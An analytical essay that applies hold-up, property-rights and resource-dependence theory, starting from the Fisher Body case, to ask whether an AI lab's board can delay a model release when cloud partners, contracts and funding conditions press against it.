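Fisher Body, which made car bodies for General Motors, was for decades the standard example of hold-up. Wright (2007), in *Klein v. Coase III*, estimated that the argument over the case had filled thousands of pages. If hold-up did not happen even there, an assessor should be slower to expect it from a cloud company.

According to Klein and colleagues, General Motors agreed in 1919 to buy nearly all its closed car bodies from Fisher for ten years. This protected Fisher, which had to build a lot of capacity for one customer. To protect General Motors, the contract set the price at cost plus 17.6%, with cost defined to exclude interest on capital. Demand for closed cars then grew much faster than expected. General Motors came to think the price was too high, and Fisher refused to put its factories next to General Motors' assembly plants. In 1926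 General Motors bought the 40% of Fisher it did not already own. Klein later added that Fisher had deliberately used too much labor and put its plants far away, because it earned 17.6% on every extra dollar of wages and transport.

Coase (2000), in *The Acquisition of Fisher Body by General Motors*, concluded that no hold-up had occurred. Every body plant that Fisher built between 1922 and 1925 stood near a General Motors plant. Coase also thought it absurd that the Fisher brothers would cheat a company they were helping to run. Fred Fisher joined General Motors' board in 1921, two of his brothers followed in 1924, and one of them took charge of Cadillac the next year. Fisher Body would also have lost its other customers if it had used wasteful methods.

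Other historians of the case reached similar conclusions. Casadesus-Masanell and Spulber (2000), in *The Fable of Fisher Body*, found that General Motors and Fisher Body's dealings before the merger showed trust rather than opportunism. Freeland (2000), in *Creating Holdup through Vertical Integration*, argued that General Motors bought Fisher Body mainly to keep the Fisher brothers and their knowledge, and partly to settle how to finance new plants. Freeland did find one real dispute over location, in which General Motors wanted a body plant in Flint and Fisher preferred to keep shipping Buick bodies from Detroit, 57 miles away. But Fisher had its largest factory in Detroit and supplied Chrysler from the area, so it had ordinary business reasons to refuse.

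Klein accepted that the new plants were close to General Motors' own, but argued that the hold-up occurred during the negotiations that produced them. In this revised account, General Motors asked in 1922 for body plants beside its assembly plants, which the contract did not cover. Fisher resisted until General Motors agreed to pay half of the extra investment. The pricing formula stayed the same, so Fisher earned a similar profit on less capital of its own. Fisher could hold up General Motors because the contract that had protected Fisher from hold-up also required General Motors to buy only from Fisher.

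Both sides agree that General Motors paid for at least some of the plants but disagree about why. Coase interviewed American businessmen in the early 1930s and learned that customers normally paid for equipment that only they would use. Records from 1922 also show that Fred Fisher proposed putting the plants on General Motors' land and having Fisher Body lease them. Klein thinks Fisher Body extracted the payment as a concession. Deciding between these explanations would require knowing whether Fisher Body's profits rose beyond what the two companies had intended in 1919.

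The price of the 1926 purchase is also inconclusive. Klein maintains that General Motors refused to pay for the extra profits that Fisher had gained from the hold-up. Freeland reports that General Motors gave $136 million in stock for shares with a market value of $92.3 million, a premium of 47%. That premium fits badly with Klein's account, although General Motors could have paid it to keep the Fisher brothers.

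The original story of badly placed factories is wrong. The revised one is possible but unproven, though it still helps show what evidence of hold-up would look like. Two well-informed companies will usually settle a hold-up by changing who pays for what, without wasting anything, so an outsider will see efficient factories and an amended contract. For a lab, the signs would be amendments made soon after it needed something its contract did not cover. A single disputed story can't show how common hold-up is, and studies of many contracts, such as those between coal mines and power stations, are a better guide.

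Freeland found much stronger evidence of a hold-up in 1934, after the merger. The six brothers had lost a fortune in the Depression and wanted options to buy 200,000 General Motors shares at $40. When General Motors refused, the brothers threatened to leave together. They had kept the body business so separate that nobody else at General Motors understood it well. Most of the executives who discussed the demand felt it was "almost a 'hold up'", but they gave the brothers options on 100,000 shares from their own holdings.

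When General Motors bought Fisher Body, it got the factories but not the Fisher brothers' knowledge. A lab's staff can likewise threaten to leave with what they know, and a partner's threat to reopen the deal is more serious if those people would go to work for the partner.

### Whether reputation restrains a partner

Coase argued more broadly that the desire for future business usually keeps companies from exploiting each other. His favorite example was A. O. Smith, a Milwaukee company that made car frames with equipment suited to General Motors, its main customer. The two worked together for decades without a merger or a serious quarrel.

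Klein and colleagues had already explained that a company will show such restraint if breaking its promises would lose it more in future profit than it would gain immediately. A hyperscaler with many customers has a lot of future profit to lose if its reputation suffers. In the worked example, the partner gains 22.5 a year by reopening the deal. If it earns 500 a year from other customers, the hold-up loses it money once the news drives away more than 4.5% of that profit. Microsoft gets roughly nine tenths of its revenue from customers other than OpenAI, so it has a strong reason to avoid a reputation for raising prices on customers who cannot leave.

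Reputation protects a lab's prices better than it protects its board's decisions. It deters a cloud partner only if the partner's other customers find out what it did and think that they could be next. They might learn of a large price increase, but they would have trouble recognizing a slow delivery as a threat, because the partner could blame a chip shortage. A bank that rents ordinary servers may also see little in common between itself and an AI lab, and may not mind if the cloud company pressures the lab to release a new model sooner.

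A partner is less restrained from reopening the deal when it could gain more by doing so or when the relationship is close to ending. Klein and colleagues noted that in the last period of a deal, a company has no future business to protect, unless it can lose the trust of others. BCLP observes that OpenAI and Microsoft have become competitors in some respects. A partner that expects to replace a lab's models with its own has less reason to keep the lab's goodwill.

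Klein replied to Coase that reputation and contracts usually do prevent hold-up, but that an unexpected event can make the gain from hold-up larger than the value of the reputation at stake. He also argued that hold-up doesn't require dishonesty, only an event the contract does not cover and a party that takes advantage of it. Coase, by contrast, had compared opportunism to fraud, and Williamson, in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*, had defined it as "self-interest seeking with guile". On Klein's view, a cloud company could hold up a lab openly and without breaking any promise, and its other customers might regard it as ordinary bargaining.

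## Reading the contracts for who decides what they leave open

In Klein's view, a hold-up needs only an event that the contract does not cover. *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986) argues that the owner of the asset concerned decides what happens after such an event. A contract can give other people particular rights over a machine, such as the right to run it at night, but the owner keeps every right that the contract does not give away. Economists call these residual control rights, and they call a contract that leaves some of them open an incomplete contract.

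Grossman and Hart used the example of insurance, where either the company or the agent who sells its policies can own the list of clients. If the two fall out, whoever owns the list keeps access to the clients, so ownership affects what each can demand from the other and how hard each will work to keep the clients happy. Agents should therefore own the list where renewals depend heavily on their effort. Grossman and Hart pointed out that American agents owned it more often in fire and casualty insurance than in life insurance, where most clients renew without much persuasion.

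A lab that rents its machines faces a similar problem when it decides how to write its software. Suppose its engineers could spend 12 on software that gets 20 more value out of one partner's chips but is useless on any others. If the two companies later renegotiate the price and split the gains equally, the lab would keep only 10 of the 20. It therefore won't spend the 12, although the two companies together would be 8 better off if it did. If the lab owned the machines, it would keep all 20. It would also keep all 20 if the software ran equally well on every supplier's chips, because its outside option would rise by the same amount. A lab that fears renegotiation therefore has a reason to write portable software, even where software written for one chip would work better. Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD and manages them "as a single, fungible pool", according to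 *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026).

Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, extended the theory to many people and many assets. They concluded that one party should own both of two assets that are of little use apart, because that is when an owner's power to shut others out matters most. A trained model and the data centers that run it are such a pair, but the lab owns the model and its partners own most of the data centers. As far as the published terms show, Anthropic has given no partner a say over when it releases a model, so Anthropic still decides that. Its partners decide what to do with their data centers beyond what they have promised. If Anthropic's board delays a model, a partner can respond by using its own rights.

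Rajan and Zingales (1998), in *Power in a Theory of the Firm*, argued that power does not require ownership. Whoever controls access to a critical resource, which can be a machine, an idea or a person, has power over the people who want to use it. People who get access can specialize in the resource and become hard to replace. On this theory, Google would have power over Anthropic even if it owned no shares, because it decides who gets its newest chips. Anthropic has some similar power, since it decides which clouds may offer Claude. It also pays each cloud a fee and signs contracts directly with customers who come through the clouds, which gives it access to customers that an ordinary reseller might keep to itself. Rijo reports that Anthropic pays such fees on nearly half of its sales.

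Some economists doubt that gaps in contracts matter this much. Maskin and Tirole showed in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* (1999) that parties who can predict what they might gain or lose can often write a contract that works as well as a complete one, even if they cannot describe the events in advance. Hart and Moore answered that such a contract can lose its value if the parties cannot commit to not renegotiating it. A lab and its cloud partner can close some gaps, for example by linking a price to the market, so an assessor should check for gaps rather than assume them.

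### What each clause does to a board's freedom

Nine kinds of clause matter most to a board that wants to delay a model or refuse a customer.

| Clause | Effect on the board | Detail to check |
|---|---|---|
| Take-or-pay minimum | The lab cannot cut its bill when it cuts its use | Whether it can postpone or resell unused capacity |
| Termination rights | A lab that can leave can save money during a delay; a partner that can leave can threaten to | Who may leave, on what grounds and with how much notice |
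| Exclusivity | The lab cannot line up the second supplier or sales channel it would need to defy a partner | Whether the clause lapses if the partner fails to deliver |
| Priority of supply | A lab with a guaranteed place in the queue has less to fear in a shortage | What the partner owes for late delivery |
| Funding released on milestones | A delay can stop money the lab was counting on | Who controls whether the lab reaches the milestone |
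| Consent rights | The partner can block a merger or a change of legal form, and ask for something in return for agreeing | Whether the list includes decisions about products |
| License to the lab's technology | The partner may be able to keep selling a model that the board wants to withdraw | Whether it covers unreleased models, and whether the lab can suspend it |
| Cap on a partner's stake | The partner cannot buy control gradually | Who can waive the cap |
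| Non-voting shares | The partner cannot elect or remove directors | When the shares gain votes |

A license deserves the closest reading because a partner with broad rights and its own copy of the model may not need the lab's permission to release it. The other clauses mostly just make it more expensive or difficult for the lab to delay a release. Licensing is a greater concern at OpenAI than at Anthropic, which has given Amazon nothing comparable to Microsoft's rights.

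### Anthropic's bills during a delay

The contracts behind Anthropic's share offering can show what a delay would cost a real board, and Anthropic's directors may soon have to consider one. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company warned investors on 2 November 2026 that it might "imminently" meet its safety policy's definition of AI that dramatically accelerates progress. Eight days later, Anthropic announced that it had met the definition, which triggers extra safety requirements.

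Zinner reports that Anthropic can end its take-or-pay agreements with Google, Amazon and Microsoft only if the supplier seriously breaches the contract and fails to fix the breach, though it can also cancel parts of the Microsoft agreement if the capacity never arrives. Stopping work for safety reasons does not release Anthropic from the minimum commitments, although those for Google and Amazon allow some adjustments and exceptions.

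Anthropic owes these minimums whether or not it delays a release, so it can't offset lost sales by cutting its compute spending below them. Suppose a six-month delay costs a lab 30 in sales and leaves it with 20 of compute it no longer needs. Under a flexible contract, it would give up the compute and lose only 10 overall, but under take-or-pay it loses the full 30. The loss is smaller if the lab finds other work for the machines, such as serving existing customers or testing the new model's safety. A board can therefore get some value from the minimum payments if it only postpones a release, but if it stops all training, the lab may have more machines than it can use.

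*Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) cites Anthropic's table of commitments, which shows $29.2 billion payable to its long-term suppliers in 2027 and $44.4 billion in 2028, excluding leases that have not started. Six months of payments would come to $14.6 billion in 2027 and $22.2 billion in 2028, so the same delay will be harder to afford a year later unless revenue keeps up.

Anthropic can leave SpaceXAI more easily. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the price was $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and either company could end the deal with 90 days' notice after the first three months. By October the two companies had raised the full monthly bill to about $3.1 billion and agreed that neither could give notice before January 2027 on one agreement and March 2027 on the other. The earliest either company could leave is early April 2027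 for the first agreement and the end of May for the second.

This exit right makes a delay cheaper. Anthropic could end a bill of $37 billion a year by paying about $9.3 billion over a 90-day notice period. But SpaceXAI can also leave on 90 days' notice, and Anthropic would probably need one to two years to replace it. Much of the capacity that might fill the gap is still uncertain. About $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments either depend on conditions, such as a supplier's ability to raise money, or can be cancelled. Anthropic expects to pay only $4.3 billion of that by September 2027.

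SpaceX's own statements suggest that it would lose little by leaving. Elon Musk, its chief executive, wrote in May that SpaceX, not Anthropic, had asked for the short term. A few days later SpaceX told the American securities regulator that it could "easily" redeploy the capacity to other customers because of the shortage, or use it for its own models. If so, SpaceX depends on Anthropic less than its revenue from Anthropic suggests. But SpaceX had a good reason to play down its dependence, because it was telling the regulator why it did not have to publish the contracts, and it would have had to publish them if its business substantially depended on them.

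A board that wants to be able to stop paying for compute also has to accept higher bills in ordinary times. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion, about half of its compute bill, on short-term capacity that costs "significantly more" than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts. The company gave this as one of two main reasons for its operating loss that quarter.

Broadcom's notes would ease the effect of a delay at first, because Anthropic could pay its chip rent in notes, for as long as that option lasts, instead of cash from sales. But the debt compounds every quarter. If Anthropic issued $10 billion of notes at 9% and repaid nothing for five years, it would owe about $15.6 billion. Rijo reports that notes issued during a "Breach Period" under the agreement carry 13%, and at that rate the debt would grow to $19.0 billion. A delay would presumably trigger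 the higher rate only if it led Anthropic to break the agreement, for instance by missing a payment. Otherwise, the notes would move part of the cost of a delay into later years.

Anthropic's smaller suppliers create a less obvious risk. Some have not yet raised the money for their chips or found a building, and $34.9 billion of Anthropic's commitment to the cloud company Lambda ends if Lambda cannot secure a lease. Anthropic warns that capacity from suppliers who rely on outside financing may be "delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered". These suppliers' lenders rely partly on Anthropic's promised payments. If Anthropic gave up revenue for the sake of safety, the lenders might charge more interest, which could raise the price of compute without any partner making a threat.

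### Funding tied to revenue and capacity

Rijo reports $30 billion of Google funding. This probably consists of about $10.0 billion in shares that Google bought under an agreement signed in March 2026 and another $20 billion that Anthropic can request until December 2030. The $20 billion depends partly on conditions in compute agreements with other companies and partly on Anthropic's revenue over the previous twelve months. Google can defer the part tied to revenue.

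A delay that merely stopped Anthropic's revenue growth would trigger this clause only if the targets rise steeply. Anthropic has not published the targets, but says it has exceeded them in the past. Its revenue has grown so fast that the twelve-month total would keep rising for a while even if quarterly revenue stopped growing. Revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and $17.0 billion in the third quarter alone. If it stayed at the third quarter's level for a year, the total would reach about $68 billion, compared with probably less than $40 billion for the year to September 2026.

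Anthropic could also manage without the money for now. Google's $20 billion is less than a sixth of the cash and short-term investments Anthropic held in September, and its share offering then raised $81 billion. The same clause would be much more dangerous for a lab short of cash. OpenAI was reportedly struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round in late 2026 (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*).

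Amazon's further $15 billion becomes available in $5 billion steps as Anthropic reaches computing-capacity milestones under the two companies' commercial agreements. Holding back a finished model should not affect these milestones, but stopping training might if Anthropic then delayed taking new machines. Amazon supplies capacity itself, so it may also have some control over when Anthropic reaches a milestone, and could delay the money by delivering late. Google has much less control over Anthropic's revenue.

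### Why a funding condition differs from a vote

The partners' investments give them non-voting shares, called Class N. According to Anthropic, these have the same financial rights as ordinary Class A shares but carry votes only where the law requires it. Before the offering, Amazon's stake consisted of convertible notes and non-voting preferred stock, as Fortune (2026) reported in June, so Amazon had no more say then. A Class N share generally becomes a voting share when its holder sells it to an unaffiliated buyer, but that buyer could not outvote the founders or choose the trust's directors.

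The caps on stakes protect the board less than they seem to, because Amazon can waive its 12% cap on its stake in Anthropic and Google can waive its 14.99% cap. The caps therefore probably exist for the investors' benefit, perhaps to keep them clear of rules that apply to larger shareholders. Anthropic also still owes Amazon $6.2 billion in older, interest-free loans, which did not convert into shares because that would have taken Amazon over its cap. When the loans fall due, Amazon can recover the money by withholding payments it owes Anthropic under some of their commercial agreements. If that happened during a delay, Anthropic would lose income just as its sales were suffering, though the sum is small compared with its reserves.

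A shareholder with enough votes can replace directors who delay a model. It has to win a vote in which other shareholders can oppose it, and if it controls a Delaware company, it owes them certain duties. A partner with a funding condition can't remove the directors, but the company loses funding if they delay. The partner doesn't need a majority, and a company enforcing its contract normally owes nothing to the other side's shareholders. However, a board with enough cash can go without the funding, while directors who have been removed can do little. Class N shares protect Anthropic's board from its partners' votes, but the partners can still attach conditions to their funding.

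A funding condition can also influence a lab's decisions without anyone enforcing it. Executives who know that $20 billion depends partly on revenue may count that money as a cost of a delay before any director proposes one. No partner would have made a demand, and the clause might never appear in the board's minutes.

### What outsiders cannot read

Anthropic blacked out Google's revenue targets in the 33 exhibits it filed with its prospectus in October 2026, along with the chip prices, the units of capacity behind Amazon's funding and several of the prices at which notes convert into shares. The rules allow a company to leave out information that it treats as confidential and that is not material, meaning it would not matter much to an investor. Redacting Google's targets is weak evidence that Anthropic did not expect to miss them, because a target it was likely to miss would be hard to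 call immaterial.

Other contracts are missing altogether. Rijo's exhibit list includes financing agreements with Amazon, Broadcom and Google and a lease of chips, but no contract to buy cloud services from Google, Amazon or Microsoft. Outsiders have to rely on the prospectus's summary of those contracts. Such summaries rarely explain who gets chips first in a shortage or what a supplier owes for late delivery, and control of access often depends on these details.

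Suppliers' filings can fill some of the gaps. Cape Fear Advisors compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' 2026 filings and counted eighteen relationships, only four of which were named by both sides. For example, Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion to the network company Akamai, but only Akamai names the relationship in its filings.

Outsiders know much less about OpenAI's contracts. Suppliers' filings and company announcements do not show whether anyone can cancel $688 billion of them, 94% of the total that AIStockWire counts. OpenAI filed confidentially for a share offering in June 2026, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). It had still not filed publicly in mid-November, AIStockWire notes, and on 4 December Landymore described the offering as still to come. American rules require a company to publish its prospectus at least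 15 days before it begins presenting the offering to investors, so the contracts' main terms should become public shortly before OpenAI lists. Until then, outsiders cannot tell how much of its compute bill OpenAI could cut during a delay.

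## Predicting when a board's legal powers stop working

An assessor who has read a lab's contracts knows roughly what a partner could do if the board delayed a model. It is harder to predict whether the board would delay it anyway. Economists have studied a similar question inside companies, where bosses often have the right to make a decision but leave it to others.

### Formal and real authority

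*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the actual control over decisions. Shareholders, for example, have formal authority over a board, but top executives may dominate the board and often approve whatever their divisions propose.

In their model, a superior has the right to choose one of several projects, and a subordinate studies the projects and recommends one. Each of them may find out what the projects are worth. The superior picks her own favorite if she finds out, and otherwise accepts the recommendation, because some projects are very bad and she might pick one of those if she chose blindly. Suppose the superior has a 30% chance of finding out and the subordinate has an 80% chance. The superior then decides in 30% of cases, and the subordinate decides in 0.7 × 0.8 = 56%, despite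 having no right to. In the other 14%, neither finds out, and they choose nothing.

Superiors approve more proposals without examining them when they oversee many people or have little time. Both problems can affect a lab's directors, who may have to judge a model days before its release. They can't rely on executives to supply the missing information, because a subordinate whose aims differ widely from the superior's does better to withhold what he knows.

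But a board that knows everything about an AI model could still fail to enforce its decisions. In *Disobedience and Authority*, Marino, Matsusaka and Zábojník (2006) studied bosses who know what they want but cannot enforce it. A dean can tell professors how to teach, but they may follow the order half-heartedly, and tenured professors are hard to dismiss. In the paper's model, an order works only if the boss would rather replace a disobedient worker than keep them, and the worker would rather obey than look for another job. Otherwise the boss often has to leave the decision to the worker, even if the worker has no better information. Consistent with the model, a national survey found that workers had more autonomy where they were costly to replace and where they had good prospects elsewhere.

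Although a cloud company never agreed to obey a lab's board, the two conditions still apply with small changes, because a board that defies its cloud partner needs to keep the lab running. The board must be willing to replace a partner that punishes a decision, and the partner must want to avoid being replaced.

In Marino and colleagues' model, the boss dismisses a disobedient worker only if replacing the worker costs less than the value of a cooperative one multiplied by the chance of getting one. Suppose a cooperative cloud partner is worth 50 to a board and switching partners costs 20. If the board has an 80% chance of finding a cooperative partner, the expected gain is 40 and it should switch. If the chance is only 20% because nearly every hyperscaler wants fast releases, the expected gain is 10, which is less than the cost of switching, so the current partner can ignore a threat to leave.

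A board can also lose real authority through habit. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999) argued in *Informal Authority in Organizations* that a boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision, so companies can delegate authority only informally, through promises that both sides have reasons to keep. If a board has let executives and a cloud partner settle release dates for years, they may think it has promised to let them decide. The board could legally take the decision back, but they would probably see that as breaking the promise.

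### Four ways a power can fail

A board may leave a power unused because it fears the response. Directors might discuss a delay, hear that it would endanger next year's chip supply, and never put it to a vote.

A board may also use a power and then have to reverse the decision. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and reinstated him five days later (Fan and Nguyen, 2025, *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*).

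Sometimes a board's decision stands but achieves nothing because people and assets leave. Suppose a board cancels a dangerous model, and the team rebuilds it at a partner licensed to use the lab's technology. The board still has authority over the lab, but the model exists anyway.

Finally, a new charter could narrow a board's power, or the holders of new board seats could outvote the directors who would use it. An investor could demand either change in return for money. The power can also stop working without any change in wording if different people take over. Nienhüser (2008) reports in *Resource Dependence Theory* that Pfeffer and Salancik thought outside control works through the choice of executives, because powerful parties prefer successors who will preserve their power. A partner that helped choose a lab's chief executive might therefore not need to change the lab's charter.

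### When a board will act

Pfeffer and Salancik described many ways in which a company can respond to outside pressure, but Nienhüser points out that they did not systematically explain when it will comply and when it will resist. None of the authors discussed so far gives a rule for boards either, but their ideas suggest a simple one. A board will use a power if

(1 − r)B > pL

where B is the benefit of the decision if it stands, r is the chance of reversal, p is the chance that a partner retaliates, and L is what the lab would lose if it did.

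Suppose a delay is worth 30 to the board, the chance of reversal is 20% and the chance of retaliation is 50%. The expected value of the delay is 0.8 × 30 = 24. If the lab would lose 40 from retaliation, the expected loss is 0.5 × 40 = 20, so the board goes ahead. If the lab would lose 80, the expected loss is 40 and the board drops the delay, although its legal powers are the same in both cases. The board drops the delay when the loss from retaliation would be more than 48.

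The same condition covers the other ways a power can fail. Evasion counts toward r, because a decision that people evade also brings no benefit. The risk that someone will rewrite the power belongs in L. If retaliation would also deprive the board of future uses of its power worth 20, L rises from 40 to 60 and the right side rises from 20 to 30, so the board doesn't act. Directors might then keep saving the power for a more serious case.

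The condition assumes that the partner retaliates even if the board backs down. If backing down prevents the retaliation, the lab suffers the loss only when the decision stands. The factor 1 − r then cancels from both sides of the condition, so the board acts whenever B is greater than pL. It would tolerate a possible loss of up to 60 instead of 48, but it would still act when the possible loss is 40 and not when it is 80.

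An assessor will find B the hardest to estimate, because it puts a value on safety and directors will disagree about it. If they have come to see fast releases as part of the lab's mission, B is low and they won't act even if no partner could hurt them. For the other three numbers, the assessor should use what the directors believe, even though they may be wrong. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* suggests that OpenAI's old board may have misread the power of its staff and Microsoft because it was far removed from the daily business. A board that knows little about the lab's contracts could just as easily give up a delay that the lab could have withstood.

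Partners can also misjudge boards. The political science paper *Decisions and Nondecisions* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1963) sets out when a threat gives one party power over another. The people threatened must understand what the other side wants, regard the penalty as a loss, care more about that loss than about what they would give up by complying, and believe the threat is real. Bachrach and Baratz add that threats often fail because people assume others share their values. For instance, a partner might threaten a lab with lower revenue and find that the lab's directors care about revenue only as far as the lab needs it to survive.

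Bachrach and Baratz also distinguished power, where a threat is enough to produce compliance, from force, where the threat fails and has to be carried out. A partner that cuts off a lab's chips has therefore already failed to get compliance by threatening to, and its most effective threats never lead to a cutoff.

### Six predictions

The condition and the theories behind it lead to six predictions about when a board's powers will work.

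1. **A power weakens as one partner's share of a lab's supply rises and as the partner becomes slower to replace.** Suppose losing all its compute would cost a lab 40 a year until it found a replacement. If one partner supplies everything and takes a year to replace, L is 40 and the board in the example acts. If replacing the partner takes two years, L is 80 and the board doesn't act. If the partner supplies only half of the compute, the two-year loss is 40 and the board acts again. The real loss probably rises faster than the partner's share, because a lab that loses a tenth of its machines can drop its least important work.

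2. **Powers fail mainly at renewals, funding rounds and requests for consent.** In the middle of a detailed contract, a partner may have to break its word to retaliate. When the contract expires, it can simply decline to renew. The same is true of an investor that has not yet promised money, or a partner whose consent the lab needs for a new legal structure.

3. **Powers fail fastest where the partner can take in the lab's staff, technology and customers.** This raises the chance of reversal or evasion. In the example with a loss of 40, the board stops acting once r is above one third. Staff can resign within days, whereas a partner would need months or years to build a replacement for the lab's models from nothing.

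4. **A partner's own dependence on the lab restrains it.** A partner has reason to retaliate only if changing the board's decision is worth more to it than retaliation costs. Suppose a delay would cost the partner 10 in sales. In a chip shortage it can rent the lab's machines to someone else, so withholding them costs it only 4 and the threat is credible. In a glut the machines would stand idle at a cost of 25, and the board can ignore the threat.

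5. **Powers survive on matters that cost the partner little.** If the delay cost the partner only 2, retaliation would not be worth 4 even in a shortage. Aghion and Tirole similarly expected a superior who deals with many subordinates to build a reputation for overruling them only on important matters. A board might therefore keep full control over safety research and small customers after losing control over the main product. There is an exception: a partner that supplies several labs might punish one over something minor as a warning to the others.

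6. **Labs respond to dependence by diversifying or integrating.** They can sign other suppliers, build their own data centers or merge with a partner. A textbook by Scott and Davis adds growth to the list, quoting Pfeffer and Salancik's argument that large organizations can better resist immediate pressure and have more time to adapt. This prediction is the easiest to confirm by accident, because a lab may sign a second supplier simply because the first has run out of chips.

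An assessor should decide what would count as evidence before looking at any case.

| Prediction | Main theory | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Share and replacement time | Resource dependence | A board delays or refuses more often after the lab adds a second supplier | Boards with one dominant partner defy it as often as boards with several |
| 2. Renewals, funding and consents | Hold-up | Boards retreat mostly in the months before a deal | Retreats are spread evenly over the life of contracts |
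| 3. Staff, technology and customers | Rajan and Zingales's theory of access | A board retreats within days of a partner's offer to hire its staff | Staff have such an offer, and the decision stands |
| 4. The partner's own dependence | Resource dependence | A partner with a lot at stake complains but keeps supplying | Such a partner withholds chips or money anyway |
| 5. Matters cheap to the partner | Real authority | The board gets its way on small matters and gives way on large ones | The partner fights hard over decisions that cost it almost nothing |
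| 6. Diversifying or integrating | Both theories | After a dispute, the lab signs new suppliers or builds its own data centers | The lab relies more on the partner that pressed it, without getting better terms |

These are tendencies, so one exception would not refute any of them. The fourth partly offsets the first, because a large supplier can hurt a lab badly but may also have built so much for it that retaliating would be expensive for the supplier.

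### Where the two theories disagree

Hold-up requires a sunk investment and a gap in the contract, whereas resource dependence requires neither. *More than a Metaphor* (Wry, Cobb and Aldrich, 2013) summarizes resource dependence theory as the view that a company's environment consists of other organizations, which have their own interests and can hold power over the company. Williamson's Nobel lecture describes a narrower subject, exchanges in which it especially matters whether the relationship continues or breaks down.

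The theories therefore make different predictions about a lab whose software runs equally well on any chip and whose five-year contract fixes price, delivery and priority. Hold-up theory implies that the lab's board is free to act, since the partner has no sunk investment or contractual gap to exploit. Resource dependence theory implies that the board might still give in to the partner in the second year, because the lab will soon want more chips than it has ordered and few companies sell them. Hold-up theory could not easily explain it if the board did give in.

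A series of demands would also help to distinguish resource dependence from hold-up. Nienhüser explains that, in Pfeffer and Salancik's view, a company that complies with demands invites more of them, because past success leads others to expect that they will succeed again. In hold-up theory, a partner that has already taken what it can get has no reason to demand more until circumstances change, for instance because the lab has invested more. If a partner's demands keep growing while the lab's investment and alternatives stay the same, resource dependence is the better explanation.

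Evidence that clearly favors hold-up is harder to find. Suppose chips are plentiful, a lab has tied its software to one partner, and the partner presses it only on matters the contract leaves open. Hold-up theory fits this case exactly, but resource dependence theory can also explain it, since the difficulty of switching and the supplier's discretion both count toward dependence. That flexibility makes resource dependence theory harder to refute, which is a weakness if an assessor wants to test it. Most labs buy scarce chips, adapt their software to them and sign incomplete contracts, so a single case will often fit both theories.

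### What it means when a board never refuses

If a partner's pressure works well enough, the board never vetoes anything, and outsiders see no sign of the pressure. Aghion and Tirole suggested measuring real authority partly by counting how often superiors overrule subordinates, but warned that people don't propose what they expect a superior to reject. Similarly, directors who expect trouble from a partner may never propose a delay.

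The stronger side may hold back too. Bachrach and Baratz gave the example of a president who sends Congress only bills it is likely to pass. All of them become law, but that doesn't show the president has power over Congress. In the same way, a partner that always gets what it asks for may have learned to ask only for what the board will accept.

Political scientists argued over this problem when interpreting a study of New Haven, Connecticut. Robert Dahl had found that a citizens' commission neither initiated nor vetoed any of the mayor's proposals, and concluded that it was virtually powerless. Bachrach and Baratz replied in *Two Faces of Power* (1962) that the commission might equally have been so powerful that the mayor proposed nothing it would object to. A lab's board that has never stopped a release could be in either position. The board might also agree with the lab's cloud partner,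 in which case neither has exercised power over the other.

Directors can give in to a threat that nobody made. Bachrach and Baratz described people who reluctantly do what they think someone else wants, then discover that they misread that person's wishes or that the person never meant to punish them. A partner could then truthfully deny pressuring the lab, even though the board held back because the lab needed the partner's chips.

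An assessor can learn more from a change in a board's behavior than from a long period in which it delays no models. If a board begins to delay models soon after the lab gains a second supplier, while its safety rules and directors stay the same, fear of the first supplier probably explains some of its earlier inaction. Former directors may remember proposals they dropped before a vote. Aghion and Tirole also suggested finding out whom people in an organization court. If a lab's executives routinely seek a partner's approval for a release date before they tell the board, that suggests the partner has real authority over the date.

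### Employees and partners with a share in the profits

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* puts less weight on dependence alone and more on who shares in a lab's profits. It builds on the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales's argument about why public companies abandon social goals. A bidder might offer a high price for a clean company, planning to make it more profitable by polluting. Small shareholders who dislike pollution may still sell, because each knows that their own shares won't decide the outcome. Directors who want to keep control therefore adopt the polluting strategy before a bidder can. Hart and Zingales's remedies shift power from ordinary shareholders to a board or a controlling owner, and OpenAI and Anthropic both protected their boards in this way.

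The chapter argues that this protection did not address the people with the most leverage. Young companies rarely have enough cash to pay for scarce talent and computing power, so they pay partly in shares. Salaried employees and suppliers owed a fixed sum usually want a stable company that can pay its bills, but a share in enormous future profits makes risky strategies more attractive to them. Unlike ordinary shareholders, these "superstakeholders" can also cripple the company by withdrawing their work or computing power.

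OpenAI's employees had a strong financial reason to want Altman back, whatever else they thought of the board's decision to dismiss him. After the dismissal, outside investors were pulling out of deals to buy employees' shares and considered valuing the company's equity at zero. A share sale in February 2024 valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before.

This account explains why someone would pressure a board, which the other two theories do not. It also includes employees, whom an assessor studying cloud contracts could easily overlook.

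The evidence for that motive is weaker. The chapter says it "can only speculate" about events at OpenAI, and Fan and Nguyen quote a staff letter that accused the board of undermining the company's mission. Employees who wanted to protect their shares would have signed it, but so would employees who were loyal to Altman or thought the directors incompetent. Partners can also want faster growth without owning shares. For example, a chip company that gets much of its revenue from one lab gains whenever a new model needs more chips.

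Owning shares in a lab may make a partner such as Amazon dislike a delay, but it also gives the partner a reason not to ruin the lab. A large stake could therefore make the partner care more about the decision and still reduce p in the condition for acting, at least for severe retaliation. It would do less to rule out a mild threat, such as slower delivery.

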